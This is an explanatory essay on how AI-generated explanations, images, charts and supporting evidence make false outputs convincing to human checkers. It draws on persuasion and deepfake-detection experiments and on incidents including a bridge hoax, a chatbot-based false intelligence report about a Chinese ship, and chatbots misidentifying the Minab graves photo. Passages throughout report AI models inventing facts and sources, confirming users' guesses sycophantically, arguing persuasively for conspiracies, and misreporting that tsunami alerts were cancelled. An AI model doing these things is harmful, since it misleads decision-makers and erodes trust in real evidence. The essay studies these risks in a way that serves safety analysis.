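The language model GPT-3 wrote the explanations by completing the sentence "This is true because" or "This is false because". One false headline reported that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The model's explanation of why this was true described a nationwide bus tour that would stop in Raleigh. The researchers call such explanations deceptive, but the model was justifying a verdict they had supplied, with no plan to deceive anyone.

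Adding up the coefficients in their regression gives the following average ratings after the AI system's verdict:

| Headline | Right label | Right label with explanation | Wrong label | Wrong label with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |

Most of the effect came from the wrong label, which raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points and lowered belief in true ones by about a point. The explanation moved belief another quarter of a point in the wrong direction in both cases. People who saw only a wrong label still believed true headlines slightly more than false ones, but people who also saw an explanation believed the false ones more. When the verdict was right, good explanations slightly widened the gap in belief between true and false headlines.

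These figures come from the published paper. An earlier version, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), reports a sample of 1,192 because it also counts a separate group who judged trivia statements instead of headlines. Both versions report the same main results for headlines.

The central result did not carry over to the trivia group. A wrong label alone had an even larger effect on trivia, raising belief in false statements by 1.19 points, but adding an explanation raised it by only another 0.01. Perhaps people with no view of their own accepted the label, so the explanation made little difference. The experiment therefore shows that explanations can make a wrong verdict more convincing, but not that they always do.

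Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Participants usually leaned towards the truth to begin with, so a wrong verdict could shift their ratings further. The larger change therefore doesn't mean that false explanations are inherently more convincing.

Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was right. Deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines less when they were invalid (coefficient −0.35), but validity made no significant difference for true headlines. In the regression, a wrong label with an invalid explanation still raised belief in false headlines by more than half a point. Much of that increase was probably due to the label, but the researchers go too far in suggesting that invalid explanations of false headlines had no effect.

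People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who said they knew more about the subject were slightly more likely to believe a false headline when it came with one.

### When true claims have better arguments

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) sets out and tests a reasonable case against worrying too much about persuasive text. People are not especially gullible, and experiments have found that strong arguments persuade them more than weak ones. True claims usually have more good evidence behind them, so a persuasive AI should be more convincing when it argues for the truth.

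Across three experiments, 2,724 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with the language model GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. They rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion.

| Instructions to the model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
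| Persuade, with safety training removed | 13.7 | 12.1 |
| Persuade, standard model | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Persuade using only accurate arguments | 4.8 | 11.2 |

In the first two experiments, the model was no more persuasive on average when it argued against a conspiracy theory than when it argued for one, although very large changes of mind were more common when it argued against. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracies as stronger and said they had learned more from them. The second experiment replicated the first with a different version of the model and new participants.

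Truth had an advantage in the third experiment. About 15 per cent of the time, the model did not really argue for the conspiracy, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. When it did try to argue for the conspiracy, it was much less persuasive than before. It still had some success, mainly by choosing true facts and leaving out the context that would have made them harmless.

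So people do respond to the quality of an argument, but they judge quality partly by the claimed facts. A model that can invent facts can make a strong argument for almost anything. True claims usually have better evidence, but this gives them an advantage only if the model has to stick to real evidence or the reader can tell when it hasn't.

In the first two experiments, participants who had talked to the model arguing for a conspiracy believed in it less after the false claims were corrected than they had at the start. But the corrections came from a second AI conversation whose instructions identified the earlier claims as false, and participants had time to read it. Someone checking an alert may have neither such a correction nor the time to read one.

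### From headlines to alerts

An officer who reads that a model has found an intercepted launch order can judge whether the order, if real, would support the alert. Danry and colleagues' results suggest that checking the logic this way catches some bad explanations. But in the few minutes available, the officer may be unable to confirm that the order exists, whereas anyone with a web browser could look into the bus tour to Raleigh. If the officer has time to check only the logic, an invented fact that logically supports the alert would pass.

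The effects measured in these experiments are still modest compared with the made-up ratio of 50. The conspiracy conversations moved people, on average, from roughly 50 to 64 per cent, which multiplies the odds by about 1.75. The same multiplier would move a checker who thought an attack 1 per cent likely to about 1.7 per cent. Some participants shifted much more than the average. One participant's belief that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 per cent, which multiplies the odds by about 100 and would move the same checker from 1 to about 50 per cent.

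This conversion deserves little weight. Costello and colleagues chose undecided people, whereas a trained checker knows that nearly all alerts are false and may be much harder to persuade. People may also be more careful when more depends on the answer. Warren and colleagues found participants sceptical of medical answers regardless of how they were labelled. But a checker might also be easier to persuade, because they may know nothing about an alert beyond what the machines report, whereas people can bring their own knowledge and loyalties to a political claim.

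Believing a headline also differs from accepting an alert, because it doesn't require the reader to do anything. An officer may have to act on an alert without believing it, as in June 1980. A persuasive briefing would only have to make the alert a little harder for such an officer to dismiss, even if it didn't convince them that an attack was under way.

Persuasive text could also lead a checker to dismiss a real alert. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, wrong explanations lowered belief in true headlines as much as they raised belief in false ones. A model that mistook a real launch for sunlight on clouds could explain that conclusion just as fluently, and the checker would have good reason to find it plausible because false alarms are so common.

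## How generated images, maps and charts make a false output more believable

A generated briefing about a missile launch can include a satellite image of the launch site, a map of the missile's path and a stock photograph of a missile. All three make the briefing look better researched, but each relates to the alert differently.

The satellite image appears to show the event. If it is genuine, it could be stronger evidence than anything in the text. To verify it, the checker needs to know which camera took it, when and where, and ideally needs a second image of the same place.

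A map, chart or track plot is only as good as the readings behind it, so the checker needs to find out whether there are any readings and then see them. Ordinary plotting software places each mark according to a number, but an image generator can draw a convincing track plot without any numbers. Even an accurate plot can mislead if its data don't describe real events, as in November 1979, when NORAD's displays accurately showed the contents of a test scenario.

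The stock photograph is decorative and would look the same whether or not anyone had launched a missile, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it offers nothing to test. But a hurried checker could mistake it for a picture of the actual missile.

### Photographs that prove nothing

Decorative images can make a claim more believable even when people can see that the images prove nothing. Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012), in *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, showed 92 students in New Zealand the names of 80 celebrities, half of them obscure. For each name, students had three seconds to judge whether a claim was true. Some students judged "This famous person is alive" and others judged "This famous person is dead". Half the names came with a photograph of the person at work, such as the politician John Key at a podium.

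For the obscure names, the photographs made students more inclined to answer "true". This happened in both groups, so the same picture of a living person made one group more inclined to believe that the person was alive and the other more inclined to believe that the person was dead. The researchers got the same result with 48 students in Canada. For familiar names, the photographs had no clear effect.

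In a third experiment, short verbal descriptions of the photographs (a white man with short brown hair, a political leader, a podium) raised belief about as much as the photographs did. A fourth experiment used trivia claims, such as that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches. Photographs again raised belief, mainly in claims people found difficult. Newman and colleagues suggest that a picture or description helps people imagine the claim, and that they mistake what they imagine for evidence. If so, decorative images or descriptions should affect a checker most when the checker knows least about the event.

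*The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013) reports that the effect outlasts the first few seconds. *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts* reports that photographs raised belief when each person saw some claims with pictures and some without, but not when every claim had a picture. Illustrating only some alerts could therefore make those alerts seem truer, while illustrating all of them might have little effect. Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021) found that photographs can even reduce belief when people have to compare two things.

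Images may also affect belief in alerts differently because alerts are bad news. Newman, Azad and colleagues (2016) asked people whether the prices of commodities such as manganese would rise or fall. Photographs of the commodity increased belief in positive claims about the future but had very little effect on belief in negative ones. However, photographs increased belief in the claim that someone was "dead", which is also bad news, as much as in the claim that they were "alive".

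Repetition makes images more believable, as it does text. Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues found that people judged pictures they had already seen more credible than new ones, whether the pictures were genuine or AI-generated (*Does repetition increase the credibility of AI-generated images?*, 2026).

Pictures do not always persuade better than words, however. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) reports an experiment in which 443 people learned of invented political scandals from text, synthetic audio or deepfakes (AI-made videos of someone saying or doing something they never said or did). The deepfakes planted false memories of the scandals but were not consistently more effective than text.

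### Charts

The best-known evidence that trivial charts persuade people comes from a 2014 study by Aner Tal and Brian Wansink. They described a new medicine to about 60 people, some of whom also saw a bar chart that only repeated a figure from the text. Of those who saw the chart, 97 per cent believed the medicine would work, compared with 68 per cent of those who had only the text. Tal and Wansink thought the chart had made the claim look scientific.

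Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen doubted this explanation and repeated the experiment four times, with 623 people in all (*Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, 2018). The chart made the text no more persuasive, and sometimes made it less so. It seemed to help people understand how well the medicine worked, though probably only a little. Four larger experiments are stronger evidence than one small one, so the claim that any chart makes a text more persuasive looks weak.

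The evidence for a similar claim about brain scans is also weak. Newman and colleagues cite a 2008 finding that students rated the reasoning in a neuroscience article more highly when it included a picture of a brain, but not when it included a bar graph. Newman and Garry later joined a team that tried ten times to replicate the brain-image result, with nearly 2,000 people, and found that the image had little or no effect.

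These experiments used charts to support a written claim, but for an operator at a console, the chart or map is often the claim itself. In 1979 the duty officers saw 200 missiles on the display without first reading a written account of them. If charts mainly help people understand, as Dragicevic and Jansen's results suggest, then a chart of false data will help an operator understand a situation that does not exist.

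There is very little evidence about operators. Nearly all the participants in this section's experiments were students, online volunteers or paid survey participants. Most looked at photographs or videos, and none was an operator reading a generated chart on a console. Operators are better trained, but they are also used to displays that are usually right about equipment status and sensor readings, so they would be more likely to trust a generated map that uses the same colours and symbols.

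### Spotting a generated image

Experiments on whether people can recognise AI-generated images have produced very different results. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, had 1,664 people judge 20 portraits each. The fakes came from two leading generators of July 2025. Participants were right 85 per cent of the time on average, but older people did worse, especially on phones. In Pavão's (2025) *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, 165 people averaged only 54 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

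Pavão deliberately chose difficult images, which probably explains much of the gap. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) reports that participants recognised 76 per cent of AI images overall, but the rate for individual images ranged from 32 to 99 per cent. A deceiver can generate many pictures and use the most convincing one, so the average matters little to a checker.

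The most relevant of these experiments tested photographs of damage instead of faces. For *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in insurance claims and consumer disputes, including dented cars, spoiled food and storm damage. A language model described each photograph, and six image generators drew a new picture from the description. The researchers showed 136 members of the public 20 images each, half of them real, and said that some might be AI-generated. Four AI models judged the same collection.

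| Source of the image | People's verdicts of "fake" | AI models' verdicts of "fake" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 40.3% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% |
| A real camera | 35.8% | 0% |

Tan and colleagues describe people's performance on the two best generators, Flux-2-Max and Gemini-3-Pro-Image, as no better than chance, which slightly understates how well participants did on Gemini-3-Pro. They called its fakes "fake" 48.5 per cent of the time, but called real photographs "fake" only 35.8 per cent of the time. Even so, a participant's verdict that a picture was real was weak evidence, because real photographs were only about 1.25 times as likely as Gemini-3-Pro fakes to be judged real (a likelihood ratio of 0.642/0.515).

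The four AI models never called a real photograph fake, so a verdict of "fake" from any of them was strong evidence. A verdict of "real" was almost no evidence when the best generator might have made the image, since the models were only about 1.06 times as likely to give that verdict to a real photograph as to one of the generator's fakes. Adding more models would not have helped much, because the four tended to make the same mistakes.

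By July 2026 newer models had become better than young adults at recognising portraits from the generators that Kim and Kim used, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). One of them, Claude Fable 5, identified all 132 fakes it was shown. But it accepted only 77 per cent of real photographs, so a checker who relied on it would have thrown out genuine evidence. The portraits were also a year old by then, and images from newer generators may be harder to detect.

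People may no longer be able to tell real video from the output of at least one generator. *DF26* (2026) reports that participants called the generator's clips fake 25.2 per cent of the time and real clips fake 24.0 per cent of the time. The generator had started from the first frames of those same real videos, so the people and places in its clips were real and only what happened next was invented. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, however, that AI material combining video, audio and text seems easier to detect than text or audio alone.

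All these participants knew they were looking for fakes, but a checker who opens a briefing to find out about a missile launch is thinking mainly about the launch.

### When people know the image is fake

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether labelling a fake removes its influence. Their participants watched what looked like secretly filmed footage of a local official, John Carter, admitting he had taken a bribe.

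In the second experiment, 87 per cent of people who saw the deepfake without a warning judged Carter guilty because of it. Among people warned beforehand that this particular video was a deepfake, 47 per cent still did so. In a control group that saw a version with noise covering the confession, 10 per cent judged him guilty. Some of the warned participants may not have believed the warning, but in the first experiment, 54 per cent of those who accepted that the video was fake still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty. A third experiment, which used a deepfake of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, gave similar results.

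These numbers are hard to interpret because Carter is fictional. Participants may have been judging what happens in the story instead of weighing evidence about the world, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 1,250 people. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and some then watched a deepfake of a witness naming a politician as the driver. A warning reduced belief in his guilt, but warned participants still suspected him more than people who had never seen the video. This case was also fictional, and the warning described the content only as "likely to be false", so some remaining suspicion could be reasonable.

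People also treat labels on images as verdicts on the claim. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people 24 social media posts each. Half the posts had AI-generated images and half had ordinary photographs, with equal numbers of true and false claims in each set. Labelling the AI images helped people slightly in rejecting the false claims that came with them, from 82.1 per cent of the time without a label to 84.9 per cent with one. But the labels also made people less willing to believe true claims with labelled images, and more willing to believe false claims with ordinary photographs. Overall, the groups that saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

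The same confusion could affect a checker. A label saying that AI generated a map describes only how the map was made, and the map can still show real radar tracks. An unlabelled photograph may be genuine but show the wrong place.

### The bridge in Lancaster

In December 2025 a false picture stopped trains on a British railway line. At 23:23 on 3 December a magnitude 3.3 earthquake struck just off the Lancashire village of Silverdale. The Jersey Evening Post's *Did the earth move for you* (2025) describes houses shaking and people going into the street with torches. Police had received no reports of damage.

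A picture then appeared on social media that seemed to show major damage to Carlisle Bridge, which carries the railway through Lancaster. *U.K. Rail Disruptions After AI-Generated Image of Bridge Collapse Circulates* (Abo Marq, 2025) reports that Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, learned of the picture at 00:30, just over an hour after the earthquake. Network Rail stopped all trains over the bridge and sent engineers to inspect it. They found nothing wrong, and the line fully reopened at around 02:00.

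The closure delayed 32 passenger and freight trains, as 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) also reports. It affected services as far away as Scotland. Few passengers noticed, because most trains at that hour carry freight or sleeping passengers, and sleeper trains run slowly enough to make up lost time. Network Rail complained about the cost to taxpayers and the extra work for its staff, though the news reports don't include a figure. The British Transport Police did not open an investigation.

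Naomi Owusu, who runs a live-news publishing company, pointed out that the light in the picture was unnaturally intense, the fallen stones looked oddly fresh, and a metal fence that normally stands there was missing. A BBC reporter also ran the image through a chatbot, which identified signs of AI generation, and visited the bridge and found it intact. The missing fence was probably the best clue in the picture, because anyone could compare it with the real place. The strange light could just as easily have come from a bad phone camera at night. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, people rejected 39 per cent of real photographs of environmental damage, so Network Rail could hardly have ignored a picture because it looked wrong.

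Network Rail could respond to the picture without deciding whether it was real. According to a written answer from Lord Hendy, the rail minister, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), it treated the picture like any unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public. In such cases staff slow or stop the trains and send someone to look, while also consulting drivers, security cameras and the sensors that monitor structures. Hendy's answer describes the general protocol, so it does not show which of those sources staff used that night.

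The picture was convincing largely because there had just been an earthquake. The earthquake made damage to the bridge more likely, so Network Rail was right to take the report more seriously than it would have on another night. But the earthquake also made a hoax more likely, because a picture of a ruined bridge gets far more attention when people have just felt the ground shake. Network Rail already knew about the earthquake, and the picture added little evidence of damage. Abo Marq calls the line closure "falling for a hoax", which seems unfair. Delaying a few slow trains for an hour and a half did little harm compared with the risk of one running onto a broken bridge.

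Stopping trains for an inspection would be harder to accept if it happened every week. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025) notes that anyone can upload a photograph of a bridge and, in seconds, have an AI tool make it look as if it is falling down. Each such picture could force Network Rail to carry out an inspection. Checking in person also works only when it is safe to wait. Trains can stand still for 90 minutes while an engineer looks at a bridge, but a missile warning officer has less than half an hour and nobody to send.

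### Satellite images

Few people can visit a missile base to check whether a picture of it is accurate. In May 2025, during a military standoff between India and Pakistan, AI-generated satellite images spread on social media, along with fabricated footage of strikes and a fake recording of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert. Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*, argues that such posts could have increased the risk of escalation before fact-checkers exposed them. The concern is reasonable because both countries have nuclear weapons, but Beaty describes no particular image and does not report that any official acted on one. The episode is evidence that people make and spread such images in a crisis, but it does not show whether the images persuade commanders.

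A fake satellite image is in some ways harder to detect than a fake photograph of a bridge. Most people don't know what a damaged airfield looks like from space, and local residents can't point out a missing fence. A forger can also add craters to a real image of the site, so that everything a reader can compare with a map will match. The useful test is to compare the image with one of the same place taken by a different satellite after the supposed attack. Governments with their own satellites can get this second image, though it may take hours. Journalists, smaller countries and AI assistants that search the web for supporting material have more difficulty getting one.

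### Dismissing genuine warnings

Seeing more fakes gives people more reason to doubt real pictures. Beaty repeats legal scholars' worry about this "liar's dividend": once people know that fakes are common, they can more easily dismiss inconvenient evidence and may hesitate when a real warning arrives. He offers no data on hesitation, but some of the experiments are relevant.

Clark and Lewandowsky also showed people a real video of Carter's confession, with an actor playing him. When a warning falsely described it as a deepfake, the share who judged him guilty because of the video fell from 90 to 66 per cent. Even a general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered viewers' belief in his guilt from 2.18 to 1.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, although they were no more likely to say that the real video was fake. The researchers recommend against using such general warnings.

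Participants in Tan and colleagues' experiment rejected more than a third of the real photographs and slightly more than half of the real receipts. If one in a hundred photographs of damage were fake, and people judged them as they did in the experiment, about 98 per cent of the photographs they rejected would be genuine. People are probably less suspicious in ordinary life than in an experiment where half the images are fake. But an organisation that has just been embarrassed by a hoax might become almost as suspicious for a while, and could then reject a real photograph of a broken bridge.

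People can also correctly recognise a picture as fake and then draw the wrong conclusion. On 29 July 2025 an earthquake off Russia set off tsunami alerts around the Pacific. Within minutes, AI-generated videos of enormous waves were spreading on social media, some apparently filmed from aircraft windows, and many drew millions of views. Grok, X's chatbot, wrongly told users that the authorities had cancelled the alerts. Anyone who recognised the videos as fake and concluded that there was no danger would have been ignoring a genuine alert, which did not depend on the videos.

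## Fabricated supporting evidence in real decisions

The false picture of Carlisle Bridge came from outside Network Rail, which treated it as cautiously as any stranger's report. False evidence can also come from inside an organisation, when a staff member asks an AI tool for help and believes the answer. In spring 2026, such a mistake reportedly brought American forces close to boarding a Chinese ship.

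Fabricated supporting evidence is supporting material that reports a fact, source or check that does not exist, whether or not anyone intended to deceive. It excludes information that used to be correct. In February 2026 an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and critics soon blamed AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites insiders who blamed people. Three senators later cited press reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. If those reports are right, a checker can catch the problem by looking at the data's date, but that check may miss an invented fact because it can carry any date.

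### How a model comes to supply false evidence

A model asked for a fact it lacks will often make up a plausible one, so asking it for a report with case studies risks getting invented ones. The consulting firm KPMG withdrew a report on businesses' use of AI, *Redefining excellence in the age of agentic AI*, after the research group GPTZero found AI-generated errors and false claims in its case studies. *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026) describes the withdrawal and notes that it is unclear how the Pentagon reviews the accuracy of its own AI-generated reports.

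A model can also invent the source for a claim. The claim may be true, but a reader who sees a reference has less reason to doubt the claim, and Ding and colleagues found that readers rarely look up the reference.

Evidence can also become false as it is passed along. When someone has a model turn an earlier answer into a briefing, the briefing may omit doubts that were in the first version and make it look as if somebody evaluated the sources when nobody did. The fictional missile strike in the Eurasia Review example spread roughly this way.

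Invented verification is the most awkward case for a checker. A checker who already doubts a photograph asks a model whether it is genuine, and the model gives a confident verdict with sources that do not support it. Because the check looks complete, the checker has a good reason to stop looking.

A model may also confirm a suspicion because the question invited it to. In that case it may not need to invent anything.

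### Questions that invite their own answer

People often test a hunch by looking for cases that fit it. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three. Those who suspected "even numbers increasing by two" tended to try sets like 8-10-12. The rule was only that the numbers increased, so these sets fit it too, and people grew more confident in their wrong guess.

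Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, adapted this task for chatbots. They recruited 557 people and made the rule "all three numbers must be even". Participants saw 2-4-6, stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. The chatbot, a version of GPT-5.1, then gave them another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions.

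| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the one told to confirm participants' guesses. Participants who got random sequences found the rule five times as often as those with the ordinary chatbot, because random numbers soon disproved their first guess. The difference in discovery rates between the confirming and contradicting chatbots could be due to chance. The confidence figures are also somewhat unreliable, since 16 per cent of the random group never gave a final rating, compared with 2 per cent of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. The task was an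 abstract puzzle that took most people about five minutes, so the results are better evidence of a mechanism than of how an intelligence analyst would behave.

In this experiment the chatbot could mislead people with true examples. It only had to choose examples that fitted what they already thought.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that a perfectly rational person would be misled in the same way if they assumed the chatbot's examples were a fair sample of the world. Suppose, using invented numbers, that many analysts each think a ship has a 30 per cent chance of carrying weapons parts. One suspicious detail is found with 80 per cent of weapons cargoes and 20 per cent of ordinary ones. Thirty per cent of the analysts ask the chatbot about weapons, and the rest ask about ordinary cargo. The chatbot has no information about the ship and makes up details typical of whatever each analyst asked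 about.

Analysts who asked about weapons will put the chance at 52 per cent on average, and those who asked about ordinary cargo will put it at 20 per cent. The average across all analysts is still 30 per cent, so as a group they have learned nothing. But each analyst feels better informed, and those who keep asking about the same hypothesis will grow steadily more confident in it.

### The Chinese ship

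On 18 September 2026, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) first reported the case of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. That spring, during the American war with Iran, a special operations analyst was looking at intelligence about the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The intelligence came from US Special Operations Command Pacific, which is based in Hawaii.

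The analyst asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and identified the cargo as components of a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to put the findings into a standard intelligence report, then sent it out. The report circulated across the military, which began planning to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called the operation off.

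All of CNN's sources were anonymous, and they did not all vouch for the same things.

| Part of the story | CNN's basis for it |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two sources |
| Military planes were in the air | Two sources |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| Hallucinations have occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community | One source |
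| The analyst used AI twice, and officials learned of it only at the last moment | No number of sources given |

The interception plan is therefore the best-supported part of the account, while the claim that war was close is one person's opinion. Boarding a Chinese ship by force could have started a dangerous confrontation, but nobody can say how China would have responded. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* puts the opinion about war in its headline and says the ship was nearly attacked, whereas CNN describes preparations to board it.

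The articles that followed add little confirmation because both rely on CNN: *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026), which carries a report by the news agency AFP, and *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026).

Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond when asked about the incident. The main official reaction came from Congress. Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the senior Democrats on the Senate's intelligence, armed services and defence spending panels, asked for the inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, to investigate the ship incident and the Minab strike and to find out whether other failures had gone undisclosed. Their letter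 cites the published reports and refers to a "potential AI-hallucination", so it does not independently confirm the story.

CNN could not learn what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and its report does not explain why officials took a second look. The chatbot's access to secret signals intelligence suggests a government system, although an analyst could have pasted classified text into a tool not supposed to have it. A former senior official told CNN that the difference may not matter much, calling the internal tools "copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

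The wording of the analyst's question is also unknown, so there is no way to tell whether it encouraged the answer. It is unclear whether the chatbot invented an item of cargo or misread a real one, such as a material with both civilian and military uses. Comparing the answer with the original intelligence would probably have exposed an invented item, but catching a misreading might have required someone who knew the material.

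### Where the checking failed and where it worked

The analyst had the best chance to catch the mistake, because they had the original intelligence and no operation had begun. CNN does not report whether the analyst compared the chatbot's conclusion with that intelligence. The mixture of sources may have made the comparison harder. Unless the answer showed which source supported each part, the analyst could not tell whether any intercept mentioned weapons.

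Several of CNN's sources thought young analysts were especially likely to trust these tools uncritically, but they gave no figures, and older colleagues often think younger ones are careless. Some older officials also complained that AI had increased the pressure to publish quickly. This complaint is more convincing, because checking a chatbot's answer takes up time the chatbot is supposed to save.

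The next chance came before the report went out. CNN mentions no reviewer, so it is unclear whether anyone else read the report first or, if someone did, whether they saw more than the finished text. The recipients seem not to have known about the chatbot, since officials discovered its role only later.

Schuler suggests that the familiar format made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. This inference is reasonable, and CNN describes such reports as a kind that military officials trust, but no official explained the decision in those terms. A report of nuclear weapons components at sea during a war would have attracted attention in any format. The format probably did most harm by not showing that the claim came from a chatbot. An officer who reads a chatbot's answer in a chat window knows what produced it and can ask what it is based on, whereas the same claim in a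 standard report appears to have already passed through an analyst's judgement.

Officials found the problem by checking the report's provenance, tracing it back to how the analyst had made it. In 1979, by contrast, officers had exposed the false attack by looking at other sensors. Tracing the report took longer than looking at a radar screen, but officials had time because a ship is slow and the military could choose when to board.

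One could argue that the system did its job, because officials prepared for a serious possibility, kept investigating and stopped before doing anything irreversible. Network Rail took a similar approach when it stopped its trains and then inspected the bridge. But stopping trains made everyone safer during the inspection, whereas sending planes and an armed boarding party towards a foreign ship creates a danger of its own. It also matters a great deal whether the late check was a routine step or somebody's hunch, because a routine step would probably catch the next false report too, but a hunch might not.

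### The Pentagon's push for speed

The military was adopting generative AI very quickly at the time. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform offering commercial AI models to its whole workforce, starting with a version of Google's Gemini. The Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) promises free training and claims, without giving figures, that connecting the model to Google Search "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations". At launch, the platform was cleared for sensitive but unclassified information, so if the ship analyst used a tool approved for secret intercepts, it was probably a different tool or a later addition to the platform.

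On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026). He ordered it to become an "AI-first" force and to give three million civilian and military staff access to leading AI models at every level of classification. Staff are to get new models within 30 days of their public release. One project will build AI agents to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

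In his memo, Hegseth asks leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo lists testing and certification among the areas where they must remove "blockers", and it sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Officials are to measure how fast they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. The memo also calls for benchmarks of model "objectivity", but its public text contains no rule for verifying a model's output before someone acts on it.

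Schuler points out that the Pentagon also has principles for responsible AI, which require that systems be traceable and reliable and that personnel exercise appropriate judgement. The January memo also has a classified annex. But officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, and that there is no single standard for verifying the information the tools generate. Another source said there was "no real guidance" on how keeping a human involved in targeting would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces.

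Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) had raised similar concerns in March. It found little evidence that the Pentagon was trying to keep users' judgement sharp, or even monitoring how AI affected it. A former senior official who had worked on deploying AI in combat suggested the pace of deployment might be the reason. An official at Anthropic, whose models military planners were using in the Middle East, said the company had not validated them for compiling target lists.

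The senators accuse the Pentagon of treating governance as an obstacle to adoption, and the text of the memo largely supports that accusation. The evidence linking the memo to the ship incident a few months later is weaker. CNN's report does not show that the analyst used a tool supplied under the strategy or skipped a check because of it.

Hegseth's case for speed is a good reason to use models to generate leads, but a much weaker reason to send a lead to a boarding party before anyone has looked at the evidence behind it. An enemy that can analyse intelligence faster may be able to act first, and a model that reads thousands of manifests could find a real weapons shipment that human analysts would miss.

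### The graves at Minab

In the same war in which the ship analyst's chatbot made a false claim look true, chatbots also made a real photograph look fake. On 28 February 2026, American strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, and Iranian authorities reported 168 deaths. A few days later, Iran released an aerial photograph of the graves in neat rows, with chalk outlines for more graves about to be dug.

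The Guardian asked Gemini, Google's AI assistant, about the photograph. According to the version of its investigation in the Macedonian newspaper Независен Весник, *Сликата на гробовите за девојчињата убиени во Минаб е вистинска*, Gemini placed the graves in Kahramanmaraş, Turkey, after the 2023 earthquake. When users of X asked its chatbot, Grok, it identified the site as a cemetery in Jakarta, Indonesia, during the Covid pandemic in July 2021. Both chatbots supplied sources, but when the Guardian checked them, either the photograph was not there or the link led to a news story that did not exist.

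The photograph was genuine. Researchers matched the site to satellite images, video, and dozens of other pictures taken from slightly different angles. Malachy Browne, an investigative journalist at the New York Times, wrote on 3 March that workers had dug the graves the day before in a previously untouched part of a cemetery about five miles from the school.

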